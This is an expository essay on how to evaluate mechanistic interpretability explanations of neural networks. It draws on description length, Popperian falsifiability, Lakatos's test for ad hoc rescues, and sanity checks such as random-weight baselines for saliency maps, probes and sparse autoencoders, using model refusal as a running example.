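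### Counting what an account saves

An account can give one output for each internal state and still be useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, considers a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. Such a record exists for every network, and it is a valid mechanistic explanation because it is causal and falsifiable. But it is not a good one, partly because it treats each input separately and so doesn't unify them. At the other extreme, Yetman notes that the most unified account of all phenomena, "what happens, happens", is uninformative.

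We can place an account between these extremes by counting bits. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* describes this idea, which statisticians call minimum description length. We can send someone a set of data by sending every item, or by sending a rule and a list of the cases where it is wrong. If the rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than the full data, the rule has captured a regularity.

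Suppose two people have the same 100 new prompts and the same record of the model's activations at the end of each prompt. One of them has also seen the outputs, so she knows that the model refused half the requests. She wants to tell the other person which requests it refused.

| What she sends | Bits for the recipe | Bits for the outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the outcomes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
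| A feature named after each output | a few | 100 | over 100 |
| A feature and threshold fixed beforehand, right on 95 prompts | 25 | 29 | 54 |
| The rest of the network (a billion weights) | 16 billion | 0 | 16 billion |

The list takes one bit per prompt. Naming a feature after seeing each output doesn't shorten the list, because she has to choose "refusal feature" or "compliance feature" 100 times, and each choice takes the same bit as the outcome. Freeborn calls theories like this "monstrous", a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. They join independent claims that each rest on a single observation, so evidence for one part doesn't support any other part.

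With the fixed feature, the receiver can work out a prediction for every prompt and only needs to know which predictions are wrong. If both people expect the rule to fail one time in twenty, an efficient code uses log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits, to confirm a correct prediction, and log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.32 bits, to report a failure. For 95 correct predictions and 5 failures, the total is 95 × 0.074 + 5 × 4.32, or about 29 bits.

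She also has to specify the feature and threshold. If they share a learned set of 32,768 features for each of 32 layers, she needs 5 bits to specify the layer, 15 to specify the feature within it (2¹⁵ is 32,768), and 5 to specify one of 32 threshold levels. The recipe therefore takes 25 bits, which brings the total to 54, a saving of 46.

The recipe is much longer if they don't already share a set of features. Sending a direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, at 8 bits per number, takes 16,384 bits, far more than the list she is trying to avoid sending. But she only has to send it once, and the rule saves about 0.71 bits on every prompt. The 25-bit recipe saves bits overall after about 35 prompts and the long one after about 23,000, as long as the rule stays as accurate as it was on the first 100.

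Counting the bits needed to state the recipe also guards against lucky matches. Suppose a researcher searches one layer's 32,768 features for one that fits the outcomes of only ten prompts. Even if every feature behaved like a tossed coin, about 32 of them would match all ten outcomes, because each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The bit count reveals the problem, because it takes 15 bits to name the matching feature and only 10 to list the outcomes.

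The result also depends on how often the model refuses. If it had refused 95 of the 100 requests, always predicting a refusal would have been right 95 times, and the feature would have added nothing to the prediction.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, follows Daniel Dennett in calling a pattern real if it has a description that is shorter than a full list and supports predictions clearly better than chance. The fixed feature meets both conditions, at least on these prompts. But a short description isn't always an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file doesn't generally help us understand its contents better, and they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps us understand.

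### Whether unification suits neural networks

The most complicated row of the table is central to a dispute about Kitcher's theory. In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that neural networks are explainable under four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, because on those accounts complexity doesn't make something less of an explanation. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replied that they had left out Kitcher's account, and that complexity does matter on his account.

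The example is a network that classifies breast tissue by density from medical images. To derive one of its classifications, we need the pixel values, all the network's weights, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. Prasetya accepts that the resulting pattern is stringent, since only pixel values can fill the blanks. But it covers only a narrow range of facts about breast images, and it needs an enormous number of premises. Prasetya considers it gerrymandering to join the premises with "and" and call them one. Prasetya concludes that networks in general can't give us unifying explanations unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow.

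Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, gave two answers. One is that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, even if it advances our understanding less. This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's theory, which counts a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set that unifies best. It would also weaken the theory badly, because if any degree of unification is enough, we lose our grounds for rejecting a set of self-derivations, which unifies to some degree.

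Their other answer is that unification is a property of whole theories, not single explanations. Researchers use the same methods on many networks, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, and the same architecture for many tasks. Neither point settles much. A method that gives plausible results for every network might be a powerful unifier or might just fit anything. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) examined the trend towards general-purpose architectures and concluded that the explanatory benefits of unification are not a reason to pursue it, at least for now.

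Prasetya's argument is stronger, but it applies to explanations that list all the weights. Interpretability researchers are looking for the smaller set of principles that Prasetya says is missing. Whether they can find one may depend on the network. Freeborn argues that both sides are wrong to expect the same answer for every network. Training usually produces a patchwork, because a network can fit its data piece by piece and then has little pressure to reorganise. It produces a single general structure only under special conditions, such as a penalty on large weights combined with a simple regularity in the task.

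Freeborn's main example is a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 makes 3. It first memorised the sums in its training data and did no better than chance on others. After much more training with the penalty in place, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers examined its internals and found that it now used one procedure, combining rotations, to add any pair of numbers. For a twelve-hour clock, a table of answers has 144 entries and takes about 516 bits to store, while the procedure can be stated in a sentence. Arithmetic is only a small part of the text that large language models are trained on, and they seem to rely instead on separate rules of thumb, using, for example, neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range.

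Freeborn describes how a network organises its own task, whereas Prasetya asks how well our explanations of the network unify. The questions are connected because a faithful account of a patchwork has to describe every patch. Refusal seems to be somewhere between a unified mechanism and a patchwork. Given what Joad and colleagues found, an account of all refusals could use several directions, each of which lengthens its recipe, or use the single mixed direction and probably have to list more exceptions.

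## Stating beforehand what the account rules out

Once a researcher has fixed the feature, the threshold and the scope, the account yields one prediction for each internal state. If a prediction fails, the researcher can still protect the account, for example by saying that something interfered with the feature. So the researcher also has to state in advance which results would count against the account. Karl Popper made this requirement central to his philosophy of science.

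### Popper's demand

Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls that his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler above all because each seemed able to explain whatever happened within its field. In one of his examples, a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man gives his life trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression, while the second had turned his impulses to good use. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

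Popper came to see this as a weakness. He preferred Einstein's theory of gravity, from which physicists could calculate how far starlight should bend as it passes the Sun. Astronomers measured the bending during a solar eclipse in 1919, and a result clearly different from the prediction would have counted against the theory.

Popper wrote that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He thought agreement with the data should count in a theory's favour only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. Predicting that a model will refuse to explain how to build a bomb isn't risky, because anyone who has used the model would expect it to refuse. If a refusal feature is supposed to cause the refusals, a riskier prediction is that the model will comply with harmful requests on which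 that feature is barely active.

### Blaming a side assumption

A failed prediction doesn't show which of our beliefs is wrong. Maxwell's *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* credits this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment always tests a group of theories together. W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

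Suppose we claim that feature 804 makes a model refuse, and we predict that the model will stop refusing if we remove the feature. It keeps refusing. The claim may be false, but we also assumed that:

- the direction we removed really was feature 804;
- removing it did no other damage;
- no later component made up for the loss;
- whoever labelled the outputs could recognise a refusal.

The experiment shows only that something in this package is wrong. Maxwell adds that we can never refute a theory with certainty, because we can never be certain of the observation that contradicts it. Popper's rules may therefore lead us to reject a true theory. Maxwell accepts this risk as long as the rules give us a good hope of detecting errors.

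Blaming a side assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit astronomers had calculated with Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory later explained the irregularity without it.

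Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such rescues, as part of a methodology that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a revised theory only if it predicts something new that its predecessor or rival didn't and observations confirm some of these new predictions. Neptune meets both conditions, Vulcan meets only the first, and a planet that no telescope could ever detect would meet neither.

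*Evaluating Explanations* reports a related test by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. A rescuing hypothesis H is *ad hoc* if it makes the awkward result more probable but gets no support from the original explanation E or from our background knowledge B. *Evaluating Explanations* scores this as P(H) − P(H | E, B), where a higher score means a more ad hoc rescue. If we would give H a probability of 0.3 on its own and 0.1 given E and B, the score is 0.2. The score doesn't fully match the verbal definition, because a hypothesis to which E and B are irrelevant gets no support from them but scores zero. We also can't easily assign a hypothesis a probability "on its own", before any background knowledge. Lakatos's test is easier to apply to a network, because we can ask what else we should observe if the rescue is true and then look.

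### Putting numbers on a prediction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas for several virtues of explanations, including how well an explanation fits the data and how much it rules out. *Accuracy* is P(data | E), the probability that explanation E gives to the data we observed. Taking the logarithm lets us add the scores of independent predictions. With base 2, the unit is the bit, and the best possible score is 0.

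Suppose a model can do one of four things with a request: refuse, help, ask a question or change the subject. Three accounts of its behaviour would score as follows.

| Probabilities given beforehand | Score if the favoured output occurs | Score if another output occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 to each output | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 to one output, the rest shared equally | −0.15 | −4.9 |
| 1 to one output | 0 | minus infinity |

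The account that gives each output 1/4 can do neither well nor badly. Compared with it, the account that gives one output 0.9 gains about 1.85 bits when it is right and loses about 2.9 when it is wrong, so it does better overall if it is right more than about 61 percent of the time. An account that is certain of one output takes the greatest risk, since a single failure ruins it.

We can't include an unfalsifiable account in the table until its author states probabilities. Whichever of the four outputs had occurred, the author would have called it inevitable, which amounts to giving each a probability of 1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so we scale each down to 1/4. The account then scores −2 bits whichever output occurs, the same as having no account.

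Someone could predict refusals just as accurately from the wording of the request, without looking inside the model, so accuracy doesn't show whether the account names the right internal part. It also doesn't show whether the author chose the probabilities before or after seeing the data.

*Precision* is meant to measure how narrow an explanation's predictions are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it in words as the expected log-likelihood of the data if the explanation is true. On this reading, precision is the average score, weighted by the account's own probabilities. The account that favours one output gets 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−4.9), or about −0.63, and the account that favours none gets −2.

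Their formula instead averages over data drawn from the set of possible observations, so the result depends on what the network does. If the favoured output occurs only a quarter of the time, the account that gives it a probability of 0.9 scores about −3.7 and looks less precise than the one that favours nothing. The verbal definition is closer to Popper's idea, because it lets us work out how much an account rules out before we know whether it is right. Both versions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we split "refuse" into polite and curt refusals, an account that treats them alike becomes less precise.

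Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish how well an explanation accounts for single observations from how well it connects them, which they call *co-explanation*. Suppose an account implies that a model will either refuse two versions of a request or accept both, with equal probability. It gives each refusal a probability of 1/2, so the two refusals score a total of −2 bits when taken separately. It also gives the pair a probability of 1/2, so they score −1 bit when taken together. The account's co-explanation is the difference, 1 bit, which comes from ruling out the cases where the model refuses one version and accepts the other.

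### Hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation must also be hard to vary. In his example, the ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that Demeter grieves whenever her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia's seasons refute it. But we could replace Demeter with another goddess, or grief with anger, and the predictions would stay the same. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Changing the tilt in this explanation changes the seasons it predicts.

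Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k(E) measures E's complexity. "Local" means that we compare E only with explanations that differ from it by a few edits, such as inserting or replacing a symbol.

The formula penalises an account for each exception added to it. For the account that gives one output a probability of 0.9, correcting a wrong prediction gains about 4.8 bits. If an exception such as "unless the request mentions a school assignment" takes 10 bits to state, it has to correct at least three errors to improve the score, assuming it spoils no correct predictions. An exception that a researcher makes up for a single failure therefore lowers the score.

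The definition doesn't choose a measure of complexity, and different measures can rank explanations differently. Swapping one goddess for another in the Greek myth changes neither accuracy nor complexity, so the myth could count as a local maximum with a flat top, where no small change is an improvement. If we exclude flat tops, we may also exclude the tilt explanation, because we can replace "tilted" with "slanted". The definition therefore has to compare the meanings of explanations rather than their wording. A local maximum may also still be a poor explanation. Someone adjusting an Earth-centred astronomy could reach a point where no small change helps, although putting the Sun at the centre would be much better.

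Finally, the formula uses only the data that the explanation was fitted to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's discussion sets a stricter test, in which any modification should also make the explanation worse at predicting new data. They doubt that explanations built from sparse autoencoders are hard to vary. Some learned features hardly affect the model's output, so a researcher can change them freely. A researcher can also always add more features.

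### Falsifiable but uninformative

The complete record of a network's calculations on one input is a falsifiable and valid explanation, but a poor one. Anyone can check a line of it by rerunning the network, and *Evaluating Explanations* points out that the whole record amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But for a model with a billion weights, the record contains roughly two billion multiplications and additions per token.

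The record gets a perfect accuracy score of 0 bits, better than the account that gives the right output a probability of 0.9. But it mostly rules out errors in copying the numbers. It gives no prediction for the next prompt, because its author has to run the network on that prompt to produce the next record. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight usually leaves the behaviour the same. If we ask why the model refused a question about medicine doses but answered one about cooking times, we get two enormous lists of numbers and no indication of which difference matters.

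### Three common rescues

When an account of a model's internals fails, its defenders usually say that something suppressed the feature, that the feature has several meanings, or that other components compensated. All three happen in real networks, so each reply is worth putting to Lakatos's test.

Suppose the refusal feature in layer 12 is well above its threshold and the model writes the phishing email anyway. The account's defender says that a later layer suppressed the feature. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers often partly cancel one another. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and in five of the seven model families they studied, that vector tends to point partly against the one added by the layer before. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), neighbouring layers average about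 −0.2. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

The defender can therefore predict that layer 13 writes against the refusal direction on the failed prompt, and that the model will refuse if we block this part of layer 13's output. But a researcher who looks for suppression after a failure will almost always find it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted about 12 reversals between neighbouring layers on an average line break, and nearly 8 even on the word "sustainability". Suppression helps to explain the failure only if it is stronger on the failed prompts than on those where the account was right. In GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, where Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers, the defender needs other evidence that suppression occurs.

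The claim that a feature has several meanings works in a similar way. In an invented example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, and a particular neuron makes it use the masculine word for "doctor". In the model's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", the neuron only expresses a gender determined elsewhere in the model.

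A sentence about a female doctor would help distinguish whether the neuron represents doctors or men. Anyone who says it represents both has to predict that it will also be active for men who aren't doctors. Each meaning they add creates more inputs on which the account could fail, unless they leave the list of meanings open.

### When compensation is a finding

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that networks repair themselves. It studies a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

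The researchers measured the importance of each attention layer (the group of attention heads in one layer of the network) in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts and let the later layers recompute. Replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

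To find out why, they measured what every later layer contributed before and after the replacement. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how later layers changed.

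This research shows what evidence a defender has to provide. Apart from a scaling factor, which the researchers held fixed, the final score is the sum of the layers' contributions. Suppose a layer normally adds 10 points to an answer's score, but replacing it lowers the score by only 3. If the network compensated, we should be able to find the other 7 points in particular later layers. If we replace the layer again while holding all the later layers at their original values, the score should fall by the full 10 points. If the defender can't find the missing points, or the score still hardly moves with the later layers held fixed, compensation doesn't explain the result.

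The evidence also limits where a defender can use this reply. Very late layers have few layers after them that could compensate. Repair was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth, so replacing an important layer there should still have some effect. An earlier explanation attributed self-repair to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. It predicted that models trained without dropout would not repair themselves, but this model was trained without dropout and did.

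McGrath and colleagues warn that a small total effect from removing a component doesn't show that the component is unimportant, and suggest that other layers are more likely to compensate when an important component is removed. The warning is reasonable, but if both large and small effects count as evidence that a component matters, the experiment can't test whether it does. The researcher has to say beforehand whether to expect compensation and in which layers. Even then, it is unclear whether to attribute the behaviour to the original layer or to the layers that can replace it, which is one way that researchers arrive at rival circuits for the same behaviour.

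### From weak to strong hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos applied Popper's requirement to interpretability. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on measurements and hypotheses that could fail. They also complained that many studies claimed to help people understand a model without testing this.

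One practice they criticised was explaining a network through single neurons. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Two years later, others removed it, and the network could still judge sentiment almost as well. After the work on the hydra effect, this result looks less decisive than it did in 2020, because the removal alone can't show whether the neuron was unimportant or the network compensated for its loss.

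Leavitt and Morcos knew that removing neurons from a finished network has limits as a test. In other work, they had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. These networks generally performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Networks therefore don't need such neurons to perform well, although a network trained in the ordinary way might still use them.

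They also showed how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. They began with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Nobody can refute this, because nobody knows what would show that these neurons aren't the foundation. The next version, which predicts that selective neurons exist, is falsifiable but weak, since some may exist by chance and do nothing. A better version predicts that removing them will make the network less accurate.

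The strongest prediction specifies how much accuracy will fall, on which images, and compared with what. If single neurons matter, removing those that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction for curves should reduce accuracy more than removing the single neurons. Either result would support one hypothesis and count against the other.

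### Current standards

Lee and colleagues' recent paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, requires a claim about a network to include a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. These requirements respond to three problems that Lee and colleagues see in current work. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the cause.

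Their most convincing success is the *concept bottleneck* network, which gets its causal units from its design. Before it reaches a decision, it has to describe the image in terms that experts have chosen. In a study of knee X-rays, predictions improved significantly when experts corrected these intermediate descriptions. But experts have to choose the concepts for each task, and researchers studying an ordinary language model have no such list.

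A claim also has to match the kind of evidence behind it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), with refusal as its main example, applies a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence of one kind doesn't by itself support claims of a stronger kind.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What they may conclude | What they may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
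| Observational | Predict refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Change the activations and count refusals | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | Find the change that would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request it accepted | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change will work on other requests |

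Joshi and colleagues think many papers draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. For example, a written description of a feature may predict which texts activate it. This is observational evidence, but researchers often take it to show what the feature represents in the model.

They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since we can run a network on the same prompt again and change one activation. It is a better objection to claims about concepts. To find out what the model would have done if it had considered a request harmful, we need to know which change to the activations amounts to considering it harmful, and this is usually what is in dispute.

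### Pass marks set in advance

The strictest way to commit to a prediction is to choose a number that the account has to reach. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann set four such thresholds for a tiny network that processes sequences of brackets. They cover how closely a specification of the network matches its outputs and its weights, and how well McCann could predict the effects of altering or removing components. The correlation between predicted and measured effects had to exceed 0.99.

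A pass mark is useful only if the account can miss it. McCann built the specification from the trained network, so the weights matched automatically. McCann's original method of predicting the effects did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. The replacement method is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that these passes are trivial and are not evidence about the mechanism. The comparison of outputs was the only real test of the original network, and the result missed the pass mark by a factor of 1.74.

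The specification clearly failed on networks trained from different random starting points, where the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann proposed that these networks work in the same way but have rotated their internal coordinates. This proposal can be tested, because it implies that a single rotation should make features learned from one network work on another. It did in the tiny networks and in nine versions of a language model with 70 million parameters. By Lakatos's test the proposal is a good rescue, although nobody has yet shown that it holds for the largest models.

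### Exploratory work

Researchers can object that these standards would stifle exploration, because nobody can set a pass mark for something they haven't discovered yet. McGrath and colleagues, for example, were trying to automate the removal of components when they got results that made no sense, and they discovered the hydra effect by following up those results. Leavitt and Morcos also call intuition an indispensable first step.

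The objection is right about how researchers look for ideas, but they still need to test what they find. McGrath and colleagues described their first examples as largely anecdotal, then measured the effect at every layer on all 1,209 prompts. An exploratory paper can present its account as a guess and name a result that would count against it, which takes a sentence or two and no extra experiments.

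Some researchers prefer what they call pragmatic interpretability, which aims to improve something measurable, such as the rate of harmful answers, without explaining the model. They don't need to test a mechanism they haven't claimed to find. Joshi and colleagues reply that these researchers still need causal reasoning to judge when a success will carry over to new conditions. If the researchers claim that their method will keep working on requests nobody has tried yet, they are making a prediction and should state what would show it to be wrong.

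## Running the method on systems that lack the mechanism

An account can make definite predictions, some of them correct, even if the method that produced it would have given an equally convincing account of any network. To check for this, we can apply the method to a system that we know lacks the mechanism. If it still returns an explanation that looks about as good, its success on the real network is weak evidence that the mechanism is there.

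Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a network has a mechanism for refusing, and a procedure finds a "refusal feature" in 95 percent of the networks that have one. If the procedure also finds such a feature in 90 percent of the networks without the mechanism, finding one raises our confidence only to about 51 percent. If it does so in 5 percent of them, finding one raises our confidence to 95 percent. A researcher who studies only the real network can't tell which rate applies.

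### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford scanned a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the false result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If there are 10,000 voxels and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by accident, about 500 will look significant even in a brain with no activity. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each voxel as the number of voxels increases.

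The paper reproduces the error in a language model. Its researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold. The researchers deliberately left out the correction and don't expect correlations this weak to survive one.

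A dead salmon's brain doesn't respond to photographs, so any pattern in the scan is noise. But a neural network with random weights still turns each word into numbers and passes them through its layers, so its activations depend on the text. A probe may therefore do far better than chance on a random network, even after statistical correction. To find out what training has contributed, we have to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with chance.

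### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered most to a network's classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several ways of making these maps on networks with random weights.

The simplest way to explain a network's score for an image is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if we changed each pixel slightly. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If we replace the weights, the explanation changes too, as it should.

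Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At each stage they compared each method's new map with its original. They tested a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Someone using such a map to look for a fault would see the same picture whether or not the network worked.

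Some other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Its maps of a bird still showed a recognisable outline after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the maps also show whether each pixel counts for or against the classification, and the randomisation scrambled these signs. When the researchers ranked the pixels from most negative to most positive, the ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

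The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their products are 0 whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore stands out on the map even if the network has learned nothing about digits. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a trained model nor training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People find such maps convincing because the maps outline the object they would have looked at themselves.

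In a second test, the researchers kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until the networks matched more than 95 percent of these labels, which was possible only by memorising them. On new images the networks did no better than guessing, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a method explains random diagnoses the same way it explains real ones, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

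### Control tasks for probes

A probe poses a different problem because it is itself a trained model. If a probe predicts parts of speech from a network's activations, the network may have computed them, or the probe may have learned which words are usually nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag every time the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so at best it labels every word it saw in training correctly and guesses the rest. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

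Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. The larger probe could have got nearly all its accuracy by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left it almost as accurate on parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

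Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that probes can identify words more easily there, not that the layer represents grammar better.

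Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline, and they take a high value to mean that the activations encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but gives a reason to doubt this inference. The control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, whereas in real English a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's tag, so it may be easier than the real task for reasons unrelated to the probe.

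*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison and so ranked the probe worst, although another of the paper's tests ranked it best. Part of the control score may come from the network, since a network that represents each word distinctly makes any labelling of words easier to learn. If so, selectivity doesn't cleanly measure how much the probe contributed.

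Even an ideal probe finds only what the activations contain. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed in 2021 that a probe can read properties that the network doesn't use in its task. Some of these come from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. A model might get the tense of every verb from its embeddings and pass it to later layers, although its task never requires tense. Shuffling the labels won't reveal that the model doesn't use tense, because the labels do match the activations, but an intervention can.

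### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same doubt on a larger scale, because researchers usually let a language model name their tens of thousands of features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on the activations of networks from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. Pythia models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The researchers compared five versions of each network:

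- the trained network;
- the network with its embeddings intact and all other weights replaced by random ones;
- the network with every weight replaced, including the embeddings;
- the network as it was before training began;
- the trained network with noise in place of its embeddings, so that the same word looked different each time.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features, basing each explanation on the texts that activated the feature. The language model was then given new texts with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. An explanation's score is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

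The noise version scored near chance. The trained network and the three random versions scored similarly in many settings. Their curves overlapped for the largest network, and large networks are the ones people most want to explain. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest network, which agrees with an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

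Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks do so well, and leave open which matters more. First, the text may already have the kind of structure an autoencoder detects. Suppose a short list of active concepts, *z*, produces the activations *x* through a matrix *D*, so that *x* = *Dz* plus some noise. Multiplying by a layer's random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus new noise. The same concepts are active, but their directions are now the columns of *WD* instead of *D*, and an autoencoder can find those too. Second, a random network may make its input look sparser than it was. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations in small experiments with artificial data and word embeddings.

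One measure did separate trained from random networks. It was the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activity. In bits, a feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features stand for more abstract things. In the random networks it tended to stay low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain accurately, which is why their scores were high.

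Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, because the noise version's features also had high entropy even though they meant nothing. We can suspect that a feature represents something learned only if it has both a good explanation score and high entropy. Heap and colleagues' result applies to average explanation scores, which other researchers had used as evidence that the features were meaningful. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

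Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the input patterns that activate each feature, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

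| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
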